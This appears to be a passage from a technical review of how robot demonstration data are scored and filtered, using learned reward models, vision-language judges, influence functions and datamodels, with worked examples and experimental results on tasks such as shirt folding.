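A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can supply a score without any robot training. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) shows such a model a video and a statement that the robot in it completes a given task, asks whether the statement is true, and uses the log-probability of the answer "True" as the reward. It repeats the question for longer and longer portions of the video to get a curve over time.

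Vision-language models tend to score robot videos as if the robot had succeeded. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to score how well a robot unfolded a shirt, but the video showed it folding one. The model wrote code that rewarded any change in pixels between frames. *D&A* therefore splits the scoring into two calls to the model. The first describes the video without the task in its prompt. The second compares the description with the task, writes down what completion would look like, and gives each frame a percentage. The first call needs a list of the objects in the scene, because otherwise the description may leave out the one that matters. On a benchmark of robot videos ranked by quality, the full method had a rank correlation of 0.626 with the true order, compared with 0.486 for direct questioning and 0.457 for the split method without the object list.

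### Reward-aligned behavior cloning step by step

Chen, Yu and colleagues use such a score in a method they call reward-aligned behavior cloning, which gives each action chunk in the training data its own weight. An action chunk is a short block of consecutive actions that many current policies output. Their chunks have 25 actions, or about 0.83 seconds at 30 actions per second.

Let $\phi(o_t)$ be the predicted progress at time $t$, between 0 and 1. The raw score of a chunk is the progress made while it runs:

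$$\hat r=\phi(o_{t+25})-\phi(o_t)$$

During training, the method keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these scores, with $\mu$ never allowed below zero. It places each score on a line that runs from 0, at two standard deviations below the mean, to 1, at two above, and clips anything outside that range:

$$\tilde w=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\hat r-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right)$$

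Two rules then override this value. A chunk with negative progress gets weight 0, and a chunk with progress above 0.01 gets weight 1. Chunks in between keep $\tilde w$. The policy then minimizes the weighted average of the chunks' cloning losses. (The published formulas also add tiny constants to avoid division by zero.)

For example, suppose $\mu=0.006$ and $\sigma=0.004$, so the line runs from −0.002 to 0.014. A training batch contains four chunks from shirt-folding recordings.

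| What the operator does | Progress $\hat r$ | $\tilde w$ | Final weight | Share of the loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folds a sleeve quickly | 0.012 | 0.875 | 1 | 61.5% |
| Folds at the average pace | 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30.8% |
| Pauses | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 7.7% |
| Drops the shirt | −0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Plain cloning would give each chunk 25% of the weight. If the four losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.45 and the weighted average is 0.246. The weighted loss no longer penalizes the policy for failing to copy the drop.

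The weight a pause gets depends on the rest of the data. Setting $\hat r=0$ in the formula gives a weight of $0.5-\mu/(4\sigma)$, so a pause gets zero weight only when the mean is at least two standard deviations above zero. If operators' pace varies a lot, $\sigma$ is large and a pause keeps nearly half the weight of the best chunks. This is a problem because such datasets most need filtering.

A robot that gained the cutoff of 0.01 every 0.83 seconds would finish the task in 83 seconds. Chen, Yu and colleagues say the threshold corresponds to finishing in roughly 90 seconds, the pace of their fastest 5% of demonstrations. Chunks in which the shirt moves toward completion at that pace therefore get full weight, regardless of who recorded them or how neat the result is.

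Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule. They drop a chunk if the predicted velocity at its end is 1 or less, and otherwise use that velocity as the chunk's weight. TOPReward's rule is much gentler. It multiplies the change in the log-probability of "True" by 0.2, takes the exponential and caps the result at 2. If the log-probability falls by 5, the weight is still 0.37, so no part of a demonstration is dropped entirely.

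### An early comparison with the true reward

Konyushkova and colleagues compared learned rewards with the ground truth on four simulated tasks: putting an object into a box, inserting one object into another, sliding an object and stacking a banana. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes. They trained policies with critic-regularized regression, a form of weighted cloning in which a second network, the critic, uses the rewards to estimate how good each action is, and these estimates set the weights. Some policies used learned rewards, and others used the simulator's own reward, which is 1 when the task is solved and 0 otherwise. They also trained policies by plain cloning of the demonstrations. Each policy was trained with three seeds.

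Plain cloning scored between one-third and two-thirds as high as the ground-truth arm. The best learned rewards came close to the ground truth, but they required either success labels on 181 to 371 episodes per task or frame-by-frame labels on 16 to 47 episodes.

The demonstrations in this study were successful episodes drawn at random from a pre-generated dataset. The paper lists human recordings as one general source of logged data, along with scripted, random and learned policies, but does not state that people recorded any of the episodes in these experiments. The study is therefore evidence about rewards and weighted cloning, and only indirect evidence about human demonstrations. The gap between plain cloning and the ground-truth arm also reflects differences in training data as well as the use of rewards, because plain cloning used only the few hundred successful episodes, while the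 reward-based policies could learn from thousands of episodes of every kind.

The study also measured how well a reward model's classification performance predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. Accuracy and recall were useless measures, because success frames are rare and a model that never predicts success looks accurate. Precision (the share of predicted successes that are real), the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve did correlate with the policy's return. Models with very high scores reliably produced good policies. At lower scores the relationship was weaker, and on the insertion task some models with poor scores still produced useful policies.

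How much reward error a policy could tolerate depended on the training method. Konyushkova and colleagues repeated the comparison with D4PG, a reinforcement learning method that trains its policy to maximize the critic's estimate directly, with no cloning term. With the true reward, D4PG did reasonably well on two tasks and scored above zero on the other two. With a learned reward it failed completely, while critic-regularized regression still did reasonably well on all four. Their intuition is that weighted cloning uses the reward only to choose among recorded actions, which limits the damage a wrong reward can do.

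### Shirt folding with learned weights

The recent experiments use real robots and human operators, and most have no comparison condition that uses ground-truth rewards. Chen, Yu and colleagues collected 200 hours of demonstrations in which people folded T-shirts by remotely controlling two robot arms. They fine-tuned π0, an existing general-purpose robot policy, in four ways and tested each resulting policy 12 times per task. The table gives the number of successes after 40,000 training steps.

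| Training method | Fold a flattened shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, all 200 hours | 1/12 | 0/12 |
| Plain cloning, only recordings under 2 minutes (20 hours) | 7/12 | 0/12 |
| Reward-aligned cloning with ReWiND, all 200 hours | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| Reward-aligned cloning with SARM, all 200 hours | 10/12 | 8/12 |

On the easier task, a two-minute limit on recording length produced most of the improvement, and the difference between 7 and 10 successes in 12 could be due to chance. On the crumpled shirt, SARM's weights helped a lot, while the length limit did not help. This is probably because a quick recording may contain little practice at judging whether the shirt is flat enough to fold, while SARM can pick out the useful moments in slow recordings.

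The more accurate reward model, SARM, also produced the better policy. Before training the policies, the team tested both models on 36 robot rollouts, 12 each of successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 of them correctly and ReWiND 27. Because the study compared only two models on one task, it can't show how accurate a reward model needs to be. It also had no arm in which people or a sensor scored the chunks, so it is unknown how far SARM's weights were from the best possible ones.

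Yu and colleagues, whose team includes several of SARM's developers, tested their own method on the same kind of task, with 20 trials per policy. They built three training sets from successful recordings, each allowing longer recordings than the last. The table gives successes and the number of successful folds per hour.

| Recordings allowed | Number | Plain cloning | Cloning weighted by WARP-RM |
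|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 seconds | 2,427 | 20/20, 31.6 per hour | 20/20, 56.3 per hour |
| Up to 90 seconds | 4,124 | 2/20, 1.5 per hour | 19/20, 27.4 per hour |
| Up to 120 seconds | 6,473 | 0/20, 0 per hour | 14/20, 16.3 per hour |

The main result is in the middle row, where the learned weights raised output about 18-fold. The top row is at least as informative, because plain cloning on the shortest recordings produced more folds per hour than the learned weights did on the 90-second set. Slower recordings made both methods worse, and the learned weights reduced their harm but did not make them helpful. A team with plenty of short recordings would have done best to start with those and then apply the weights.

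A further test indicates that the gain came from removing slow chunks, and that removing only backward movement helped little. With the threshold at 0, which removes only the chunks in which the model predicts backward movement, the method kept 97% of the chunks from the 90-second set and succeeded 3 times in 20. With the threshold at 1, which removes every chunk slower than the reference pace, it kept 34.4% and succeeded 19 times. The policies trained by plain cloning tended to get stuck in small repeated adjustments until time ran out, which is consistent with slow chunks being the problem.

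The score does help identify mistakes, though. Yu and colleagues compared it with mistakes that independent annotators had already marked in 452 expert recordings. Its AUROC for telling mistaken frames from productive ones was 0.83, against 0.61 for arm speed and 0.68 for the change in the shirt's visible area. Few of the recordings contained a marked mistake, so these figures rest on a small sample.

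In this study, policies trained with SARM's weights on a narrow set of short recordings succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, but those trained on a broader set, which included recordings of up to 90 seconds, succeeded in only 2. With WARP-RM's weights, policies succeeded in all 20 trials on both sets. On the broader set, however, SARM's rule kept 66.6% of the chunks and WARP-RM's kept 33.7%, so the difference could reflect the strictness of the cutoff more than the quality of the reward model. The soft weight that reward-aligned cloning gives to slow chunks may also have contributed to SARM's low success rate.

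### A simulated test with equal amounts of data

To remove that difference, Yu and colleagues ran a simulated task in which two robot arms put six bottles into a bin within about a minute. They had 2,438 demonstrations. Every selection method kept exactly 31.5% of the chunks, and they tested every policy on the same 512 starting scenes.

| Selection method | Bottles placed per scene | Bottles per hour | Scenes with all six placed |
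|---|---|---|---|
| None (all data) | 3.885 | 237 | 9.4% |
| Random | 3.770 | 230 | 10.9% |
| ReWiND | 3.781 | 231 | 9.4% |
| SARM with true stage boundaries | 4.191 | 265 | 20.5% |
| SCIZOR | 4.299 | 270 | 19.1% |
| DemInf | 4.332 | 271 | 18.8% |
| WARP-RM | 4.533 | 290 | 25.0% |

SCIZOR is another model that learns from the time between frames, and DemInf is a statistical method that scores whole recordings. This experiment is the strongest of the recent ones because it includes a random subset of the same size and enough scenes to measure small differences. WARP-RM beat DemInf by 19 bottles per hour, with a 95% interval of 9 to 29, and also led with a second training seed (287 against 261).

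Discarding 68.5% of the chunks at random lowered performance by only 0.115 bottles per scene, or about 3%. On the nut-and-rod task, discarding half of 300 demonstrations at random had lowered the success rate by 9 points. With thousands of demonstrations, discarding data does little harm, so even a moderately good score can help. ReWiND's score was no better than random selection here, although its weights had seemed to help with the crumpled shirts. Its labels are positions within a whole recording, which give little information when one recording contains many similar pick-and-place movements.

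Yu and colleagues call the SARM arm an "oracle" because the simulator supplied the true boundaries between stages. The arm did not select data by ground-truth outcome or quality, since the model still estimated progress within each stage. Two learned methods without privileged information beat it. The simulator could have shown which chunks ended in a dropped or misplaced bottle, but no arm used that information to choose the data.

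### General-purpose models as judges

SARM and WARP-RM are trained on one task at a time. TOPReward, D&A and RynnValue are meant to produce scores for tasks the model has never seen, so a team would not have to train a reward model.

TOPReward tested its weights on six tasks with a small single-arm robot, including stacking cubes, putting a pen into a cup and putting a doll into a box. For each task, the researchers recorded 50 demonstrations, fine-tuned a pretrained policy with and without the weights, and ran each policy 10 times, giving partial credit for completed subtasks. Weighted cloning scored higher on every task, totaling 40.67 points out of 60, against 28.67 for plain cloning and 12 for the policy before fine-tuning. Its lead on any single task was between 0.66 and 3 points out of 10, too small to mean much. But if the weights made no difference, weighted cloning would lead on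 all six tasks only about once in 64 experiments. The study had no ground-truth condition, and no condition with the same weights shuffled among the chunks, which would have shown whether the gain came from the scores or from some side effect of uneven weighting.

Memmel and colleagues used D&A to filter data for a harder task, in which a two-armed robot had to nudge out a particular book, grasp it and put it on a table. They recorded 50 good demonstrations and 100 poor ones, in which the operator disturbed other books before finishing the task. They ranked all the chunks by the progress D&A predicted over each one and trained a policy on the top 35%. Its successful rollouts took 18.8 seconds on average, against 28.5 for a policy trained on all the data, and their times varied much less. The policy trained on all the data had a competitive success rate, so the demonstrated benefit of filtering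 is speed and consistency. Filtering with TOPReward or Robometer worked poorly because both gave similar scores to good and poor chunks.

A success check could not have served as ground truth in this study, because all 150 demonstrations succeeded. The experimenters did know which 50 were good, because they had recorded them that way. A policy trained on those 50 would have been a natural oracle arm, but the text does not include one. Since a third of the demonstrations were known to be good, the experimenters could also tell in advance that a cutoff at 35% of chunks would be about right. A team without that knowledge would have to guess the cutoff.

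Huang and colleagues used RynnValue to filter data for four tasks at once. They recorded about 100 successful attempts per task, kept the failures that happened along the way, pooled everything, and discarded the segments that RynnValue rated as low quality. They ran each policy 20 times per task. Average success rose from 35.0% (28 of 80 rollouts) to 42.5% (34 of 80), but results differed greatly across tasks.

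| Task | All data | Filtered by RynnValue |
|---|---|---|
| Put bread into a basket | 30% | 70% |
| Serve a steak with a spatula | 70% | 75% |
| Put a box into a drawer and close it | 40% | 0% |
| Move a box with two arms | 0% | 25% |

Huang and colleagues say the collapse on the drawer task likely happened because the cameras did not show whether the grip was firm or whether the box lined up with the drawer. RynnValue probably rated some necessary movements as poor, and the filter removed them. The team did not test keeping only the attempts that people had marked as successes, although it had those marks.

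They also replaced Robometer with RynnValue as the source of progress estimates in reinforcement learning, keeping everything else the same. Policies trained on recorded data succeeded in 82.5% of trials on average with RynnValue and 63.8% with Robometer. For policies trained by trial and error on the robot, the success rates were 72.5% and 52.5%. The two models had been much closer on a benchmark of ranking robot videos by quality, with rank correlations of 0.704 and 0.655.

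One arm of this experiment used only the true outcome. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure, and the policy received −1 at every step until success. Learning from recorded data with that reward alone gave 22.5%, about the same as plain fine-tuning (23.8%). The arms with learned rewards received the same human success marks plus the predicted progress. The result therefore shows that progress estimates add a great deal to a success label that arrives only at the end, but not that they can replace it.

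### False positives and false negatives

A reward model that scores demonstrations can rate a bad one as good (a false positive) or a good one as bad (a false negative). A rough calculation shows how much harm each error does when the score is used to choose which data to keep.

Suppose the filter keeps $n$ good demonstrations. One false positive adds a bad one, and a policy that copies the mixture behaves badly about $1/(n+1)$ of the time. If the bad behavior lowers the success rate by $d$ points, the cost is about $d/(n+1)$ points. One false negative leaves $n-1$ good demonstrations. If imperfect copying costs $k/n$ points, as in the faster of the two rates for cloning, the cost of losing one is

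$$\frac{k}{n-1}-\frac{k}{n}=\frac{k}{n(n-1)}$$

A false positive lowers success by an amount proportional to $1/n$ and a false negative by an amount proportional to $1/n^2$, so false positives do more harm once the dataset is larger than about $n=k/d$. The random-half result on the nut-and-rod task implies $k\approx2{,}700$. With 150 good demonstrations, a false negative then lowers success by 0.12 points. A false positive that always fails the task ($d=100$) lowers it by 0.66 points, more than five times as much. One that is merely clumsy ($d=20$) lowers it by 0.13 points, about as much as a false negative.

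That last case is the usual one in human datasets, where nearly every recording ends in success. A team choosing among successful demonstrations has less reason to worry about false positives than it would if the data included failures. When the team keeps a fixed fraction of the demonstrations, each bad one it selects also takes the place of a good one.

The calculation treats good demonstrations as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for the loss of coverage when false negatives all fall on one part of the task. This seems to have happened in the drawer task, and average accuracy over all chunks would not have shown it. A team can check for the problem by counting how much data remains for each stage of the task, or reduce it by giving low-scoring chunks a small weight instead of zero.

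In reinforcement learning, false positives and false negatives differ much more in the harm they do, because the limit on how much selection can multiply a bad behavior no longer applies. If the reward model consistently scores a bad behavior highly, that behavior can come to dominate what the robot does.

Memmel and colleagues saw a reward model confuse objects when a robot had to put fruit into a bowl. The starting policy kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. TOPReward gave high scores for both the cone and the banana, and after reinforcement learning with that reward, the policy succeeded 5% of the time. With D&A, which gave the cone a score of zero, it reached 100% in about 90 minutes. In TOPReward's own study, its scores had improved cloning on all six tasks. People in those demonstrations were attempting the right task, so TOPReward had few chances to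 do harm by confusing objects.

False negatives usually slow reinforcement learning down without misdirecting it. A robot that gets no credit for a good attempt can try again, whereas a discarded demonstration is lost. False negatives become serious when they remove nearly all of the reward signal. Huang and colleagues got only 22.5% from success marks alone, which suggests that a policy may learn little from a reward that is correct but rare.

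The better-performing experimental arms were partly protected from the model's errors by how they combined the human mark with RynnValue's estimate. The human mark determined whether an attempt counted as a success, and RynnValue's estimate only added credit for movement toward the goal. A false positive from the model could therefore mislead the robot about how to reach the goal but could not turn a failure into a success. In a separate run on the drawer task, this combination reached 90% success with the same model that had reduced success to zero when used as a filter. Among other differences in training, reinforcement learning kept the segments that the filter had discarded.

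## Scoring demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy

Smoothness formulas and reward models rate what a recording shows, without using any information about the resulting policy. A tidy, successful demonstration can therefore get a high score and still make the policy worse. The alternative is to estimate how much the policy's success rate would change without that demonstration. Measuring this directly would take millions of rollouts and a new training run for every demonstration, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate it from a single trained policy, or from many small policies that take little compute to train.

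### Influence functions

An influence function is a formula from statistics that describes how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. CUPID, a method by Agia and colleagues, applies it to whole demonstrations.

Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the average cloning loss over all $M$ recorded steps, and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the sum of the losses on the steps of demonstration $i$. If that demonstration gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, training minimizes $\mathcal{L}+\epsilon\,\ell_i$, and at the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ the gradient is zero:

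$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$. The expected return $J$ depends on $\theta$, so the chain rule gives the effect of the extra weight on performance:

$$I_i=\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla J^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

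Removing the demonstration corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/M$, so the predicted change in return is $-I_i/M$. If $I_i$ is negative, the predicted return is higher without the demonstration.

The remaining difficulty is $\nabla J$. The return depends on how the nut slides and the gripper slips, and nobody has a formula for that. A standard device from reinforcement learning, the log-derivative trick, avoids the need for one. The probability of a rollout $\tau'$ is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the policy's part depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the environment's part drops out:

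$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\Big[R(\tau')\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau'}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\Big]$$

Substituting this into the expression for $I_i$ gives CUPID's score:

$$I_i=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\Big[R(\tau')\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau'}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}K\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

$$K\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(s,a)$$

$K$ measures how much the log-probability of one action in a rollout would rise if one recorded action were given more weight. To score a demonstration, the experimenter runs the policy several times and labels each rollout 1 for success or −1 for failure. For each rollout, the experimenter sums $K$ over all pairs of rollout actions and the demonstration's recorded actions, then multiplies the sum by the label. The score is the average of these products over the rollouts.

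In the earlier example, ten people picking up a nut recorded 10 handle grasps and 6 edge grasps in one state, and the cloned policy took the handle with probability 0.625. We assume the policy gets one grasp per rollout, which succeeds on the handle and fails on the edge. With one adjustable parameter, the score is easy to work out by hand. The table gives $K$ times the return for each combination.

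| Recorded action | Rollout takes the handle, return 1 (62.5% of rollouts) | Rollout takes the edge, return −1 (37.5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle grasp | +0.60 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| Edge grasp | −1.00 | −1.67 | −1.25 |

A recorded handle grasp raises a demonstration's score through both kinds of rollout, because it makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. Each clean demonstration contains one handle grasp and scores 0.75. Each clumsy one contains two edge grasps and one handle grasp and scores −1.75, even though all the demonstrations ended in success.

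The formula predicts that dropping one clumsy demonstration raises the success rate by 5.5 points. Retraining on the remaining 13 actions raises it by 6.7 points. For dropping all three, the formula predicts a success rate of 79%, while the retrained policy reaches 100%. The formula gets the ranking right, which is enough for selection, but it underestimates the size of the effect because it extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in weight.

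To make the calculation feasible for large networks, CUPID compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection and approximates $H$ from products of gradients. Agia and colleagues used diffusion policies, which have no simple expression for the log-probability of an action. Replacing the log-probability with the policy's training loss worked poorly, because the recorded steps with the highest influence rarely resembled the rollout steps they were supposed to have influenced. Agia and colleagues instead used the squared size of the network's output, which other researchers had found to track the effect of removing training data better in image generators. Even with these approximations, scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy.

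### A classifier of successful and failed rollouts

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* presents a simpler method, Demo-SCORE, which uses rollouts without tracing them back through training. In its running example, a robot puts a spoon in a rack. Some people pick up the spoon by the edge of its bowl, which works for them but tends to slip when the robot copies it. The policy's failed rollouts should therefore look like the unreliable demonstrations, and its successful rollouts like the reliable ones.

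The method trains a policy on everything, saves it at several evenly spaced points in training, and runs each saved version a number of times. Ten rollouts per version can be enough. For each version except the last, it trains a very small neural network to predict from a single state whether the rollout containing that state ended in success. Each classifier could simply memorize the quirks of its own version's rollouts, so the method keeps the one that predicts best on the last version's rollouts, which none of them saw in training. If $q(s)$ is that classifier's predicted probability of success, demonstration $i$ stays in the dataset when

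$$\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t q(s_{i,t})>\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the average of $q$ over the rollout states that the classifier trained on. Demonstrations survive if they look more like success than the average rollout does, and the number that survive isn't fixed in advance. Across simulated and real tasks with deliberately mixed demonstrations, policies trained on the surviving data succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than policies trained on everything.

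The classifier scores states without using the actions taken in them. In the nut example, every operator passes through the same state just above the nut, and that state gets the same score whichever grasp follows. The classifier can separate the operators only by later states, such as a gripper closed around nothing. It also learns whatever distinguishes success from failure, including things that caused neither.

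### Three simulated tasks

Agia and colleagues compared these methods on three robomimic tasks (lifting a cube, placing a nut on a rod, and a two-arm transport task), each with 300 human demonstrations sorted by operator skill. In one experiment they removed demonstrations from a random two-thirds of the data, and in the other they started with a random third and chose which new demonstrations to add. CUPID can select new demonstrations because it can score ones the policy has never trained on. Each method could use 100 rollouts for scoring. They measured success rates over 500 rollouts per policy, spread across the last ten checkpoints, and averaged them over three seeds.

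The baselines for CUPID included DemInf, which uses no rollouts. It scores a demonstration by its contribution to the mutual information between states and actions, which is high when the actions in a dataset vary widely but each one is easy to predict from its state. When removing data, DemInf kept demonstrations with higher average skill labels than any other method except the oracle, which selected by the labels themselves. Policies trained on CUPID's selections matched or beat those trained on DemInf's, although CUPID's selections had lower average labels.

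Demo-SCORE did poorly on these tasks, as did a rule that ranked demonstrations by how closely their states resembled those of successful rollouts. Agia and colleagues attribute this to successes and failures passing through similar states when the operators differ mainly in skill. They reimplemented Demo-SCORE from its published description, which could account for some of its poor performance.

CUPID-Quality produced the best policies. It averages CUPID's score with a second score that penalizes demonstrations whose influence on individual rollout actions is extreme or erratic. On the two-arm task, its policy succeeded more often than the published diffusion policy, though it was trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations and had less than a tenth as many parameters.

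CUPID-Quality also beat the oracle arm in three of five cases. The five cases were removing data on each of the three tasks and adding data on two of them. There was no adding case for cube lifting because the starting policy already succeeded every time. With three seeds per case, this is weak evidence about which method is better in general. Selecting by the operators' skill labels steadily raised the average skill of the training data but lowered the success rate on two of the three tasks.

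Both methods used privileged information. The oracle used the identity of the person who recorded each demonstration, and CUPID-Quality used the simulator's check of whether each of 100 rollouts succeeded. The rollout information was at least as useful as the operator information. The experiment is therefore no evidence that a score without access to ground truth can beat an oracle.

The influence formula cannot predict what happened on the nut task, where removing almost any demonstration hurt. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the demonstrations cancel, so their scores add up to zero. In the nut example, the seven clean demonstrations contribute 5.25 and the three clumsy ones −5.25. Unless every score is zero, some are negative, and the formula predicts that dropping those demonstrations will help, even if every recording in the dataset is useful. It accounts for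 the change in the mixture of behaviors but not for the accuracy lost by having fewer examples. CUPID can therefore rank demonstrations but doesn't indicate how many to drop, which Agia and colleagues list as an open problem.

### A knot, a bin and a bookshelf

Each simulated task mixed demonstrations from operators of different skill. Agia and colleagues also built three tasks on a real robot arm, in which the demonstrations differed in other ways as well. They allowed 25 rollouts for scoring the demonstrations and ran each final policy 25 times.

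| Task | How the demonstrations differed | CUPID | DemInf and CUPID-Quality | Demo-SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying a figure-8 knot | Four tiers, from steady motion to uneven pace with retries | Success rose by 38% on average | Both helped, and CUPID-Quality beat CUPID | Discarded some good demonstrations |
| Tucking a bin under a receptacle | 80 slid the bin, 40 lifted it | Success rose from 0% to 84–88% | Policies kept sliding and failing | Could not run without any successes |
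| Pulling a book from a shelf | Direction of pull tended to go with background color | Success rose from 44% to 84% | Almost no gain | Blamed the wrong feature |

Quality scores worked well on the knot task because it requires precision and the poorer recordings were worse examples to copy. On the other two tasks, training on the steadier-looking demonstrations led the policy to learn the wrong behavior. Lifting the bin takes more steps than sliding it and varies more from one recording to the next. DemInf and CUPID-Quality scored that variation as poor quality and discarded lifting and sliding demonstrations fairly evenly, so most of the remaining demonstrations showed sliding. Sliding failed once the experimenters shifted the weight inside the bin.

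The comparison with DemInf is somewhat unequal. CUPID's 25 rollouts took place after the weight had shifted, so they provided information about the test conditions that no offline score could have had. A team that scored its data before the shift would have had no reason to prefer lifting.

The exact influence formula does not explain CUPID's success on the bin either. The original policy failed every time. If every rollout returns −1, a small change to the policy does not change the expected return, so every demonstration's true score is zero. (In the nut example, a handle grasp would score $-0.6\times0.625+1\times0.375=0$.) The approximate score need not be zero, because it uses the squared size of the network's output, which is not a log-probability. Most likely the method gave low scores to demonstrations that resembled the failing policy's behavior, which was sliding. This worked because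 sliding caused the failures. If a loose gripper had caused them instead, the same calculation would probably still have given low scores to the most common behavior.

The bookshelf data contained 60 demonstrations of a horizontal pull on a lone book against a white background, 20 of a vertical pull on a book with another on top against a white background, and 40 of the same vertical pull against a dark background. Three-quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull, and the cloned policy used that pull too often in white scenes.

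A stacked book appears in that policy's failed rollouts but not in its successful ones, so a classifier trained on them learns to treat it as a sign of a bad state. Filtering with this classifier removes demonstrations of the vertical pull, the behavior the policy lacked. CUPID instead removed demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background, because they had pushed the policy toward the action that knocked the stacked book off.

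### Predicting the result of training

Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, estimate a demonstration's effect by treating the whole training process as a function to predict. The input is a subset $S$ of the data, the output is the performance of the policy trained on it, and the prediction is a sum with one term per training example:

$$\hat f(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$$

This is a linear datamodel. Once the coefficients $\beta_i$ are known, the best subset of a given size is the set of examples with the largest coefficients.

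One way to find the coefficients is to draw many random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, train a policy on each, measure its performance $P_j$, and fit the sum by least squares:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(P_j-\sum_{i\in S_j}\beta_i\Big)^2$$

In the main simulated experiments, Dass and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks, each on a random tenth of the data. Training took 60 to 70 GPU-hours, and they used the same policies for 50 tasks. For larger policies they used an influence function again. They gave each example an adjustable weight and differentiated the final performance with respect to the weights, working backward through the last 100 steps of training. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the policy.

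Measuring $P_j$ by real success would take far more resources than the training. If each of 10,000 policies ran ten times for 30 seconds on a physical robot, the rollouts would take about 35 continuous days. Success is also not differentiable, which rules out the second estimator. Dass and colleagues therefore use the negative cloning loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task as a proxy. A policy scores well if it predicts the demonstrated actions for states in recordings it never trained on.

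### Real success against held-out loss

Dass and colleagues tested this substitution directly, which few studies of proxies have done. In MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, they estimated one datamodel from rollout success rates and another from held-out loss, using the same regression for both. They used each datamodel to select the top 10% of a large mixed dataset, then trained a policy on each selection and compared the policies' true success rates. Only the selection of data differed between the two arms.

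On a task where the robot carries an object past a wall, selecting demonstrations by held-out loss gave a policy only slightly worse than selecting them by real success. Replacing the regression with the gradient-based estimator lowered performance slightly further. The policies trained on the selected datasets all succeeded about seven times as often as one trained on the full mixture, while a policy trained only on the few target demonstrations failed almost every time.

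The comparison covered four tasks: the one with the wall, closing a box, unplugging a peg and turning a dial. On all four, selecting demonstrations by the proxy gave slightly lower success rates than selecting them by real success, and both beat training on all the demonstrations. Dass and colleagues describe the loss from using the proxy as small, but they plot the success rates without printing the values.

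The test was easier than choosing among human demonstrations that all succeeded. Scripted controllers recorded the good data, and about three times as much data came from exploration by a reinforcement learning agent whose average success rate was 21%. A useful score had to identify data for the right task among 50 and reject aimless movement. Telling a skilled operator from a slightly less skilled one on a single task requires finer distinctions, and a small bias in the proxy could matter more.

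The usefulness of held-out loss also depends on the quality of the held-out demonstrations, which in MetaWorld were five expert recordings per task. If a team instead held out demonstrations at random from the ten people picking up the nut, the held-out set would contain the same mixture of grasps as the training set. Its loss would be lowest when the policy takes the handle 62.5% of the time, which the policy already does, so every demonstration would score zero apart from sampling noise. The proxy works when somebody has already picked out a few demonstrations worth copying. CUPID doesn't need such a set, because the success labels on its rollouts distinguish the two grasps.

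The loss also treats every moment of a task as equally important. On the LIBERO benchmark, Dass and colleagues found that doubling the weight of the states just before a grasp significantly improved the selection of demonstrations. That adjustment relied on human knowledge of where manipulation fails.

The LIBERO experiment did use human data. From 4,500 teleoperated demonstrations of 90 tasks, DataMIL chose the most useful 10% for each of ten new tasks. Another experiment used recordings from many laboratories and robots to train policies for real robots. The table gives average success rates in percent. For the real robots, it compares DataMIL's selection with a random one of the same size, because the full dataset was too large to train on.

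| Training data | LIBERO, 10 tasks | Real robots, 4 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Target demonstrations only | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| Plus all other data (LIBERO) or a random selection (real robots) | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| Plus data chosen by the best similarity method | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Plus data chosen by DataMIL | 37.8 | 61.0 |

Similarity methods select recordings that resemble the target demonstrations. On LIBERO, DataMIL led the best of these methods by 1.4 points and came first on only two of the ten tasks. Its advantage was much larger on real robots. In one setting, it led the best similarity methods by 18 points, even though the data it selected from included no recordings of that setting's robot. In the simplest of the four settings, a similarity method was slightly ahead. Each real-robot result comes from one training run and between 14 and 39 rollouts.

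Dass and colleagues also inspected the recordings that DataMIL ranked highest and lowest for the real robots. The two groups tended to look alike, often showing the same robot and coming from the same dataset, so a person sorting by appearance would have grouped them together. They probably differ in their actions, since two recordings can show nearly the same scene but contain different commands for the arm.

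### Errors in judging the rollouts

CUPID and Demo-SCORE compute their scores from rollouts labeled as successes or failures, so the scores cannot be more reliable than those labels. On a real robot, a person or another proxy has to supply the labels.

Random mistakes do limited damage. If each label is wrong with probability $e$, a rollout whose true return is $R$ has an expected label of

$$(1-e)R+e(-R)=(1-2e)R$$

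Every demonstration's expected score shrinks by the same factor, so the expected ranking stays the same. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the expected scores shrink to 80% of their original size, and more rollouts can make up for the weaker signal.

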